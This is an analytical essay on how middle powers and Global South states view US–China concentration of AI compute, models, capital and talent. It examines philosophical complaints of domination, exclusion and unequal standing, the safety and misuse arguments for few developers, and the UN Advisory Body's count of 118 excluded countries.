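# How Middle Powers and the Global South View a US–China AI Duopoly

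## Who holds AI capability, and who does not

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and have most of the computing hardware that runs them. Many other governments object to this, as do the African Union and the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that the UN Secretary-General set up in 2023. The panel found that 118 countries were in none of the seven leading AI governance initiatives it examined. India, Brazil and Canada have complaints of their own. Some of these complaints concern what the two leaders might do with their lead. Others would stand even if both behaved impeccably, because a country has grounds to object if it has no voice in the decisions or loses its access when a supplier changes its mind.

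Commentators often describe the United States and China as an AI duopoly, meaning that they hold most of the capability to build advanced AI. The term, which in economics describes a market with two sellers, fits AI only roughly. The two countries are far from equal, the balance between them differs across layers of the technology, and several steps in making an AI system belong to neither. A related term, concentration, can mean that a few states or companies hold a large share of AI capability, or that they make a large share of the decisions about AI. One can occur without the other, and capability is easier to count.

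### Compute

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is the layer of AI capability with the best figures. The newest national shares, dated October 2026, come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection by the research institute Epoch AI. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Chips from before 2022 hardly affect the total, because world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since then, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

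The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts the US share of newly acquired compute at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more heavily on weaker chips. Epoch AI works mainly from customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

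Outsiders have limited information about China's computing power and probably underestimate it. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Even if the 10% figure for China's share left out all of this smuggled compute, the corrected share would be around 15%, still only about a fifth of the American share.

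China's domestic chip production will not soon close its gap in computing power with the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cruder measures of AI capability make China look closer to the United States than it is. The consultancy BCG (2026) puts the power capacity of all data centres at the end of 2025 at more than 50 gigawatts in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. But most data centres can do ordinary computing, and BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI-specific hardware as China.

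### Models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, sets it at 10^26 computing operations in training.

China comes much closer to the United States in the number of "notable" AI models. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. These numbers are rough because Epoch AI picks the models by hand and credits a model to a country if even one of its authors works at an institution there. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. Comparing those figures with the 2025 ones would wrongly suggest rapid growth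 in both countries, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. On a consistent count, Stanford HAI found that releases fell in 2025.

The number of models is a poor measure of how good they are. In August 2026, Poleg charted the same database with each model weighted by the compute used to train it, and found that the United States and China had nearly all of that compute. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% figure dates from the spring. US companies have released much stronger models since, and by December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind.

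China's clear lead is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. According to BCG, Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. They are also cheap. In BCG's comparison of each country's top model in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25.

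For a country that builds neither, this difference in form may matter more than a few months of quality. Developers released 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 through an API, the most common method. Customers send their requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off access. BCG recounts that a US government order in June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest model. Nobody can recall a model that a ministry in Brasília already has on its own machines, though the ministry still depends on having those machines and on chips made by others.

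### Money and people

Capital is distributed even more unevenly than compute. Stanford HAI, in the economy chapter of its index, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $344.7 billion worldwide. US companies received $285.9 billion of that, or 83%, and Chinese companies received $12.4 billion. Britain came next with $5.9 billion, and France, Canada, India and Germany each had around $4 billion. Brazil is not among the fifteen places in Stanford HAI's chart, which ends with Sweden at just under $1 billion.

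The Chinese figure is too low as a measure of national effort because it leaves out the state's "guidance funds", public investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread over those years, that money would not close the single-year gap of $273 billion, but it does make the 23-to-1 ratio that newspapers often quote rather misleading. The difference in capital spending by large technology companies is less extreme, with more than $400 billion in the United States in 2025 and $63 billion in China, according to BCG.

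Researchers are the layer for which a table of national shares would be most misleading. Stanford HAI's count of leading AI authors and inventors has 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, but it does not cover China. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. A count by *The Economist*, cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), also puts the two countries in front. Attracting graduates from other countries was long the great advantage of the United States, but it may be losing that advantage. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

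Research output tilts towards China. Its institutions produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Chinese applicants received 74% of the AI patents granted that year, and American applicants received 12%. But patents are weak evidence of capability. Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of their patents abroad, according to MUFG, and American patents receive more than half of all later citations.

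### What other countries hold

Neither the United States nor China is self-sufficient in AI chips. American companies design most of them, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the leading ones. TSMC depends on suppliers in other countries. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis whose figures deserve some caution, lists the main ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sell about 88% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply over 90% of certain chemicals. China has a hold on raw materials, with some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*).

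The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each have something that neither leader can easily replace, but it is less clear what they can do with it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and distinguishes the positions held by a country's firms from those located on its territory. The two often differ. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's firms hold one, and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to establish that the government controls anything.

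That warning applies with some force to the new data centres of the Gulf. Epoch AI's 2025 data lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, equal to over 40% of the capacity of all data centres in the European Union at the end of that year. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, American companies will help to operate it, and OpenAI is named as the user of the first gigawatt. A Saudi project of up to 500 megawatts relies on several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. India's largest planned site in the same list, a gigawatt centre that Reliance Industries is building in Gujarat, will also run on Nvidia chips. These projects would raise the share of compute located outside the United States and China much more than the share that a government could keep running against American wishes.

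Outside the United States and China, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train and release their own general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that both fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, based on estimated training compute.

### How far from a duopoly

Economists have a standard way to put a number on concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Take each holder's share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

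H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when one holder has everything and 0.5 when two holders split everything equally. Dividing 1 by H gives the equivalent number of equal-sized holders, which is easier to picture.

In May 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips working together) and China had 15%. H, the sum of the squared shares, was between about 0.585, if many countries shared the other 10%, and 0.595, if one country had it all. That is equivalent to about 1.7 equal players, so world compute was more concentrated than if the United States and China had split all of it evenly.

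The same sum works for the other layers. The last two columns use only the American and Chinese shares, so they give the lowest possible H and the highest possible number of players.

| Layer | US | China | Others | H, at least | Equal players, at most | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.585 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 0.528 | 1.9 | Epoch AI |
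| Private investment, 2025 | 83% | 4% | 13% | 0.689 | 1.5 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 0.429 | 2.3 | Stanford HAI |

The term "duopoly" is close to literally true only for models. In compute and capital, China is a distant second to the United States, so the term overstates China's position.

The first two rows do not show that compute is spreading out, because their data come from different kinds of sources. The 2025 shares come from a database of clusters that covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, according to *Epoch AI*, a brief on the website Tech Jack Solutions, while the 2026 shares come from trade in chips. The latest purchases suggest that compute is becoming more concentrated. If 78% of new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026, the American share alone contributes 0.608 to the index for that period, more than both leaders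 together contributed in the 2025 data.

The index has a worse defect for assessing outsiders' complaints, which is that it barely reflects how capability is distributed among them. If ten countries share the last 10% equally, they add 0.001 to H. If a hundred countries share it equally, they add 0.0001. The change might be enormous for the ninety countries that went from nothing to something, but it lowers H by only 0.0009.

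The index also treats each country as one owner, which hides how few companies own most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, so owning compute is not the same as building the best models. A country's share also does not show the terms on which it holds its compute, because compute on rented American chips counts the same as compute the country could build and repair alone.

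### Names for everyone else

Countries outside the two leaders go by several names, and each name draws the boundary in a different place.

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Scholars of international relations disputed the term well before it was applied to AI. Schwab and colleagues note that some define it by military and material strength, and others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions or what a state calls itself. Writers on AI have tended to use it for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for states that cannot escape dependence on the two but could gain more control over their own deployment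 of AI.

Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power without regard to wealth, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate how models are built, but has some control over how companies deploy them through its market, regional influence or lawmaking. The definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting unusually demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several members of the G7. France and Canada qualify only because Mistral and Cohere are still below the compute threshold for frontier developers. One large enough training run in Paris would remove France from the category without changing its diplomatic weight.

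The Global South is a political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The name does not match the geography, since all of India lies north of the equator and Australia is not included. Some authors prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies that term to countries in the same regions that have suffered social and economic marginalisation and whose communities others have cast as ethnic minorities. This definition depends more on how outsiders have treated a country than on its present income.

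Neither "middle power" nor "Global South" means the same as "outside the duopoly". The Chinese government places China in the Global South, and Okolo and Raji's wording appears to count it within the Global Majority, as an exception that has built great AI capability. Canada, a middle power, complains about the concentration of AI capability, but Okolo and Raji name it alongside the United States and Britain as a place where computing power, data and expertise have accumulated.

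India and Brazil can each be classed as both a middle power and a country of the Global South. Segal counts India as a middle power, while Okolo and Raji count it as a Global Majority country. Stanford HAI's figures support both descriptions. India has more leading AI authors and inventors than any other country in the count except the United States, but about 1.2% of the world's private investment. Brazil is not on Segal's list, but it meets the test that Schwab and colleagues set, and it belongs to the Global South on any usual definition. Either government can therefore present itself as a large market that expects a say in decisions or as a developing country that others have left behind, and the two positions do not always call for the same remedy.

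## What it means to call concentration a harm in itself

A health ministry might object to the concentration of AI capability because its hospitals have worse diagnostic software than hospitals in Boston or Shanghai. Better software would resolve that objection, since the ministry does not mind how many countries make it. Other objections are to the concentration itself, and these are harder to state, partly because "a harm in itself" can mean two different things.

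Read strictly, the claim that concentration is a harm in itself means that a world in which two countries hold most AI capability is worse than one in which many do, even if the difference affects nobody. It would follow that destroying the leaders' data centres would improve matters in one respect even if no other country gained any chips, which few people would defend. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The diversity of objections to inequality*, grants that this abstract kind of equality is an appealing ideal, but thinks that arguments for equality get most of their urgency from more specific reasons. A looser reading, which fits governments' objections better, is that concentration is a harm in itself if it places people in a relation that wrongs them, such as being at somebody's mercy, whatever the consequences.

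### Four complaints

Most objections to the American and Chinese lead contain at least one of four complaints:

- **Lost benefits:** other countries get less from AI than they could.
- **Domination:** they live under a power that somebody could use against them.
- **Exclusion:** decisions affect them, and they have no say.
- **Unequal standing:** others treat them as lesser members of the world.

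In *Does global inequality matter?* (2001), the political theorist Charles Beitz draws up a similar list for global inequality in general. He sets aside the disputed idea that equality has value for its own sake and examines poverty, humiliation, the loss of self-government and unfair political procedures.

The simplest complaint is about lost benefits, and providing more of those benefits would resolve it. Scanlon describes the humanitarian objection to inequality in the same way. Under that objection, the gap between rich and poor matters only because the rich have something to transfer. The objection weakens as the poor become better off, even if the gap stays the same or widens.

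One party can dominate another without ever interfering in its choices. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on AI and liberty, uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other is in a position to make. The definition belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, whose standard example is a slave with a kindly master who never gives an order. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at will.

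*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) extends the idea to whole peoples. Separate states would remain, but no people would be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. Including corporations suits AI, because a supplier's licensing terms can constrain a country as much as a foreign government's export rules can.

The idea also has a history in the Global South. Getachew (2019), in *Worldmaking after empire*, shows that anticolonial thinkers saw empire as domination that extended beyond one country's rule over another and rested on unequal integration into an international order. AAIHS's *The Impossibility of Black Sovereignty*, a review of the book, notes that Getachew connects these thinkers' idea of self-determination with Pettit's idea of liberty. On this account, a country can have a flag and a seat at the UN and still belong to the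 international order on unequal terms.

The claim that exclusion is a harm rests on what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, reaches the principle by asking why only the people of a given territory vote together. Goodin thinks the best answer is that neighbours used to affect one another more often, deeply, widely and certainly than distant strangers did. Proximity is now a poor guide to those effects, so people far away should have a say in a state's policies when those policies significantly affect them.

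This is awkward to apply to AI. Goodin would create a higher tier of government with limited powers, and everyone would have an equal vote in electing its representatives. Equal votes would be fair there because the tier would handle many matters, and people with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. A body that dealt only with AI would be closer to a water board, Goodin's example of a case where votes might have to depend on stakes. But people asked to state their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also argues that if interests entitle people to take part, it is far from obvious that everyone should take part equally. The principle supports giving Kenya or Chile a say in decisions about frontier models, but it does not settle how large that say should be.

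The idea of unequal standing comes from the relational theory of equality. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) contrasted this theory with those that define equality by how much each person has. For Anderson, people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the others could accept, and when they take consultation and recognition for granted. People can be equals in this sense without having equal amounts of everything. An American citizen needs the same number of votes as everyone else and needs to be able to read, but does not need a doctorate.

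It matters a good deal whether countries need equal shares of frontier AI to stand as equals, as citizens do with votes, or only need enough of it, as with the ability to read. If enough will do, a country with dependable access to good models could stand as an equal without ever training one. But if advanced AI gives a decisive military advantage, a country may need as much of it as the others have. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) treats whether AI will give such an advantage as an open question.

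Only the complaint about lost benefits depends wholly on how the United States and China behave, and they could end it by sharing those benefits. They could ease unequal standing by treating other countries with more respect. They could also ease exclusion by inviting those countries to take part, though participation that they can revoke is only a favour. Good conduct does little to reduce domination, because domination consists in what the two powers could do, whether or not they do it.

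Governments rarely call concentration a harm in itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), they pursue "AI sovereignty" because they fear relying too much on a handful of providers and those providers' home countries. Sovereign AI is AI that a state can build, run or direct to a meaningful degree without another state's consent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three motives for it: national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. Technological sovereignty includes avoiding reliance on foreign technology, so it comes close to a complaint about domination. Soft power is nearly the opposite, because a state that seeks it wants influence over others.

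The four complaints are therefore a reconstruction of what a government would have to mean for its objection to be sound. A minister who speaks of "overreliance" may be objecting to domination, worrying about the damage from an outage, or simply promoting domestic industry.

### Whose complaint it is

Applying these ideas to states raises a difficulty. Goodin wants votes for people, and Anderson writes about citizens of a democracy, but the objections to an AI duopoly come mostly from governments. *What's wrong with colonialism*, by the philosopher Lea Ypi, faces the same problem. Ypi argues that the wrong of colonialism lies in a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. According to *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018), Laura Valentini objected that Ypi leaves it unclear whether those terms are denied to the colonised individuals or to the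 people as a collective.

Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from domination by other states. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this and argues for a more inclusive rule. A dictator who wins a seat in an AI forum has not given the people at home a say, and may use a national AI programme to watch them more closely. But those people also suffer if a foreign supplier can switch off their hospitals' software, and they have no other government to object on their behalf. Complaints about domination are strongest when they come from governments that can plausibly speak for their populations, but even when a government cannot, no one abroad has a right to dominate its people.

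### Two thought experiments

In the generous duopoly, two powers hold all frontier AI, but they share every benefit and never coerce anyone. In the third-leader case, the state that complains acquires capability equal to theirs. Both are thought experiments that remove something from the real situation to show what remains of a complaint.

| Complaint | In the generous duopoly | For a state that becomes a third leader | For the states still outside |
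|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits | Vanishes | Vanishes | Remains unless the leaders share |
| Domination | Survives | Largely vanishes | Survives, perhaps weaker |
| Exclusion | Survives | Vanishes | Survives |
| Unequal standing | Survives in part | Vanishes | Survives |

In the generous duopoly, other countries by stipulation don't lose any benefits, although the gap in capability is as wide as ever. They are still dominated, because generosity doesn't change what the two powers could do to them or what consequences the two powers would face for doing it.

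Some philosophers would say that nothing is left to complain about. Ian Carter, whom *Digital Domination* lists among the defenders of liberty as non-interference, would judge by the probability that the powerful will interfere, which here is zero. If only the leaders' goodwill keeps it at zero, an election in Washington or a change of leadership in Beijing could end it, and nobody outside would have a vote in either. If an enforceable treaty or a rival source of supply keeps it at zero, the two powers cannot interfere at will, so there is no domination by Pettit's definition either. The two views do disagree, but about perfectly reliable goodwill, which no actual government can offer.

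*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that reliance on foreign providers may constrain policy even without formal political coercion. A ministry drafting an AI liability law, for example, may soften it for fear that the supplier will leave, even if nobody has threatened this. The softened law is a further harm caused by concentration, separate from the complaint of domination.

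Exclusion would also still be a harm in the generous duopoly, though for slightly different reasons from Goodin's. Goodin favors joint decisions largely for their results, since people whose conduct affects one another tend to be better off when they decide together. That reason would give little support for including others if two powers already gave everyone the best possible result. But those two governments would still decide what counts as a benefit, which languages come first and how much risk of disaster the world should run for faster progress. Anderson's account covers this better, because it gives people a right to take part in discussion and gives others a duty to listen, regardless of the outcome.

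The complaint about unequal standing survives in part. Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that mails compensation cheques to citizens with letters explaining that they are untalented or repulsive and that their betters have decided to make it up to them. Anderson thinks leaving out the letter would not help much if pity were still the reason for the payment. Two powers that gave away compute because the rest of the world could not manage alone would be doing the same thing. They could do better by offering it as something they owed to partners and by justifying their decisions in terms that others could accept. The complaint about unequal standing therefore depends more on how the two powers behave than the complaint about domination does.

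### If the complaining state becomes a third leader

All four complaints mostly or entirely disappear for a state that joins the United States and China as a leader. It has the benefits, and it can respond to pressure with pressure of its own, which is a form of what Pettit calls antipower. The other two cannot easily settle anything important without it, and nobody treats it as a junior member.

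The state may have cared about more than its own place, even if it stopped objecting to concentration once it became a leader. A released prisoner also stops complaining of imprisonment, but the complaint was still fair. How the new leader treats the countries it has left behind is better evidence of what it cared about. If three states split all AI capability equally, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would be 0.33, a third lower than the 0.5 of an equal duopoly, but 190 of the UN's 193 member states would still have no AI capability.

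If the new leader had argued that no people should live at another's mercy, it now owes those 190 states the checks it used to demand. An argument that a country of its size and history belonged at the top creates no such obligation, because that complaint was about rank. A state seldom has to choose between the two arguments while it is outside. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) observes that states seeking technological independence often try to build a "third pole" to compete with the United States and China. Either argument could support that policy, and India, which has its own ambitions in AI, may one day have to say which one it holds.

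The anticolonial movements that Getachew describes faced the same choice on a larger scale. They sought a right to self-determination at the United Nations, regional federations, and changes to the rules of the world economy known as the New International Economic Order. The right and the new economic rules would have applied to every country, so a state that demanded them would contradict itself if it dropped the demand after becoming powerful. The federations were closer to a third pole because they pooled strength for their members.

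A third leader might still help other countries, since a small state under pressure from one supplier would have two others to turn to. The number of leaders therefore affects domination, but less than the difficulty of switching suppliers does. Replacing a chip can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even where an equivalent chip is on sale. And if the three leaders agreed on terms among themselves, the small state would gain nothing from the third.

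### The argument from domination

Domination is the complaint that comes through the generous duopoly most nearly intact, so it is worth setting out as an argument:

1. The United States and China control AI capability that other states need and could replace only slowly and at great cost.
2. They can withdraw it, alter it or attach conditions to it, at will and with impunity.
3. Living under such a power wrongs the people under it, even if nobody ever uses it.
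4. Spreading the capability, or sharing control over it, would reduce the power without bringing about something worse.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that other states have a complaint. Premise 4 is needed only for the further claim that someone should change the situation, so an objection to premise 4 alone leaves the complaint intact.

A critic of premise 1 can point out that dependence runs both ways, since both leaders rely on other countries for their chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* calls this asymmetric interdependence. It gives some protection to the Netherlands and Taiwan but none to Bolivia. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that almost every state outside the two leaders gets frontier capability through programming interfaces and cloud services, and so depends on commercial decisions by foreign firms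 and regulatory decisions by foreign governments. The premise is weaker wherever an open-weight model some months behind the best is good enough. It is true of most countries, but to very different degrees.

Anderson argues that a relation of domination violates freedom even when people enter it by consent or contract. A free choice among the options on offer does not justify the set of options. This is a general reply to the usual objection to premise 2, which is that users consent. Nobody forced a ministry in Jakarta to buy an American model, and the contract it signed binds the seller too. In practice, however, the seller's government can override that contract. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* reports that Anthropic disabled two models for every customer to comply with the US order of June 2026 against foreign users.

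Consent has some force as a defence. If a buyer can leave easily, no seller has much power over it, and signing a contract does show consent. That is why the same work defines digital sovereignty partly as the practical ability to change suppliers. The same test applies to the "sovereign" clouds and models that companies now sell as a service.

The words "with impunity" in premise 2 are more open to doubt. If a supplier cuts off some customers, some of the others will start looking for alternatives. Leicht argues that a great power might hurt its own strategy by driving important partners to its rival. Rivalry between the United States and China is therefore a partial check on both, and the two probably dominate other countries less than a single leader or a cartel would. This check most helps countries that both powers want as partners. Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly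 little leverage. Every country's leverage would shrink if the two powers confined their best models to trusted allies, since each country would then have to pick a patron.

One objection to Premise 3 is that the leaders earned their position. American companies took large risks with their own money, and Chinese engineers did excellent work with worse chips. One possible answer is that the leaders did not earn it alone, since foreign researchers, data and components went into every frontier model. This answer could draw on Scanlon's principle that participants in a cooperative enterprise have, on the face of it, equal claims to what it produces. But Scanlon also allows that someone might make the claims proportional to contribution, and a defender of the leaders could add that the component suppliers have already been paid.

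A better reply is to grant that the leaders earned their lead but question what that entitles them to. Suppose a family honestly builds the only bridge into a valley with its own money. It has a good claim to charge a toll, but not to decide from day to day who may see a doctor on the other side. Scanlon treats unacceptable control over other people's lives and an unfair process as separate reasons to oppose inequality, and a perfectly fair process can still lead to unacceptable control. The objection that the leaders earned their lead has some force against the complaint about lost benefits, because it supports their right to profit from their work, but it has very little force against the complaint about domination.

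### The safety case for few developers

The remaining objections concern premise 4. The more important one is that a few developers can coordinate on safety more easily than many. If frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, through an accident or loss of human control, everyone able to build it must agree on precautions. Each additional developer makes agreement harder, because the number of pairs that have to trust each other rises from one with two developers to 45 with ten.

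The odds also get worse with numbers. Suppose that each developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n developers does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total is about 2% for two developers and 9.6% for ten. For any fixed p, the total is lower with fewer developers.

The argument's weak point is that it holds p fixed. Two rivals who each fear that the other will win may skip precautions they would otherwise take. If racing raised p to 5% for each of them, the total risk would be 9.75%, slightly higher than for ten developers at 1%. Nobody knows the true values. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the two leaders would cooperate, which their small number does not provide. Taken at face value, the argument also favours one developer over two, which few people in Washington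 or Beijing would accept if that developer were in the other country.

An even better reply separates concentration of capability from concentration of decisions. Coordination may require keeping the number of developers small, but that doesn't limit how many countries can oversee them. A handful of developers could work under rules that many states helped write, with inspectors from countries that build no AI themselves. The order of June 2026 shows how the present arrangement can work against safety. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the institutions that lost access reportedly included the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models. One government's decision, made for its own reasons, seems to have interrupted an outside check on the systems that worry people.

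The safety case for concentration may still succeed. If a world with ten frontier developers really were several times more likely to end in disaster than a world with two, that would be reason enough to prefer two, and states under their power would have to accept it. Domination would still harm those states, even though the added risk of disaster would outweigh that harm.

### Arming bad actors

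The objection from misuse has the same structure. Wide access to powerful models would also give them to terrorists, criminals and reckless governments, who could use them for cyberattacks or perhaps to make weapons. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall them. Leicht suggests that if misuse became harmful enough, even China could be forced to release fewer models openly. Many countries would then lose their main alternative to renting access, so they would have more reason to complain of domination just when the case for overruling that complaint was strongest.

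In reply, advocates of wider access can point out that giving a capability to more states does not mean giving it to everybody. A group of governments could run a frontier model in a guarded data centre without publishing its weights. The objection also covers only models that are dangerous in the wrong hands, so it offers no reason to hold back a tool that reads X-rays. And if the United States and China alone decide who counts as a bad actor, they are exercising the power at issue, and they will be tempted to put a commercial rival or an unfriendly government on the list.

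These replies narrow the objection considerably. It is still a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, even if the leaders' motives are mixed, but a much weaker one against letting other states help decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

Even when a harm is outweighed by something else, those who bear it may be owed something in return. The obvious precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament. Many of those states think the nuclear powers have kept the disarmament promise badly. A country that accepted a small number of AI developers for the sake of safety could also reasonably ask for terms, such as a guarantee of supply or a right to inspect, and would have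 good reason to want terms that the developers' governments could not revoke.

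## Exclusion from decisions: the UN advisory body and what followed

Exclusion from decisions is the one complaint about an AI duopoly that a UN body has tried to count. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, puts the number of left-out countries at 118. The figure is sound, but it measures which governments signed certain documents, which is narrower than who has influence over AI.

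The Advisory Body grew out of a 2020 proposal by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and began work in October 2023. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), which accompanied the report. Members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of governments or employers. They published the report as a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point. The report is expert opinion under the UN's name, and no state has to accept it.

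### How the count works

The Advisory Body recorded which governments were party to seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024), and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024). Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Another 68 countries were party to at least one, most of them to only one or two. The remaining 118 were party to none.

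| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

This result depends partly on the choice of sample. One of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could belong to all seven. Without that statement, nine countries would have belonged to all six remaining initiatives. Dropping it would not change the figure of 118, because every G7 member also belongs to the other six.

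The Advisory Body's most important counting rule excluded the UN's own initiatives, so it left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Assembly adopted the first of those resolutions unanimously, so counting it would have reduced the number of countries in no initiative from 118 to zero. The omission is defensible because the purpose was to show that only the UN includes every country, but the statement that "118 countries are party to none" is true only of initiatives outside the UN.

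Two more rules raise the number. Regional initiatives, such as the African Union's AI strategy, do not count as involvement. A country's own government must also have endorsed the text, so belonging to the European Union or the African Union is not enough.

Endorsement is also a crude measure of participation. A government that signed the Bletchley declaration counts the same as one that helped to draft a treaty. Some of the 118 could also have endorsed the OECD principles, which are open to countries outside the OECD. In footnote 16, the Advisory Body doubts that this openness will bring in enough countries fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI. The footnote does not mention that a country that signs a finished text had no part in writing it.

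### What the Advisory Body objected to

The Advisory Body wrote about concentration in several places, but what is concentrated, and in whose hands, varies. In paragraph vii of the executive summary, it wrote that AI development is concentrating power and wealth on a global scale. In paragraph 40, it described the wealth and decisions as belonging to a handful of private developers, mostly multinational corporations. In paragraph 46, it wrote that a widening digital divide could limit benefits to a handful of states and individuals. In footnote 16, it described decisions about international governance as being in the hands of a few countries and companies.

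Most of these passages treat concentration as a cause of other harms. Paragraph 46 is almost entirely a complaint about lost benefits. Box 4 of the report sorts the risks of AI by who or what is vulnerable to them. It puts "power concentration" and "technological dependency" at the top of the economic list, alongside the underuse of AI and the protection of intellectual property. A philosopher in Pettit's tradition would have classed concentration and dependency as political risks.

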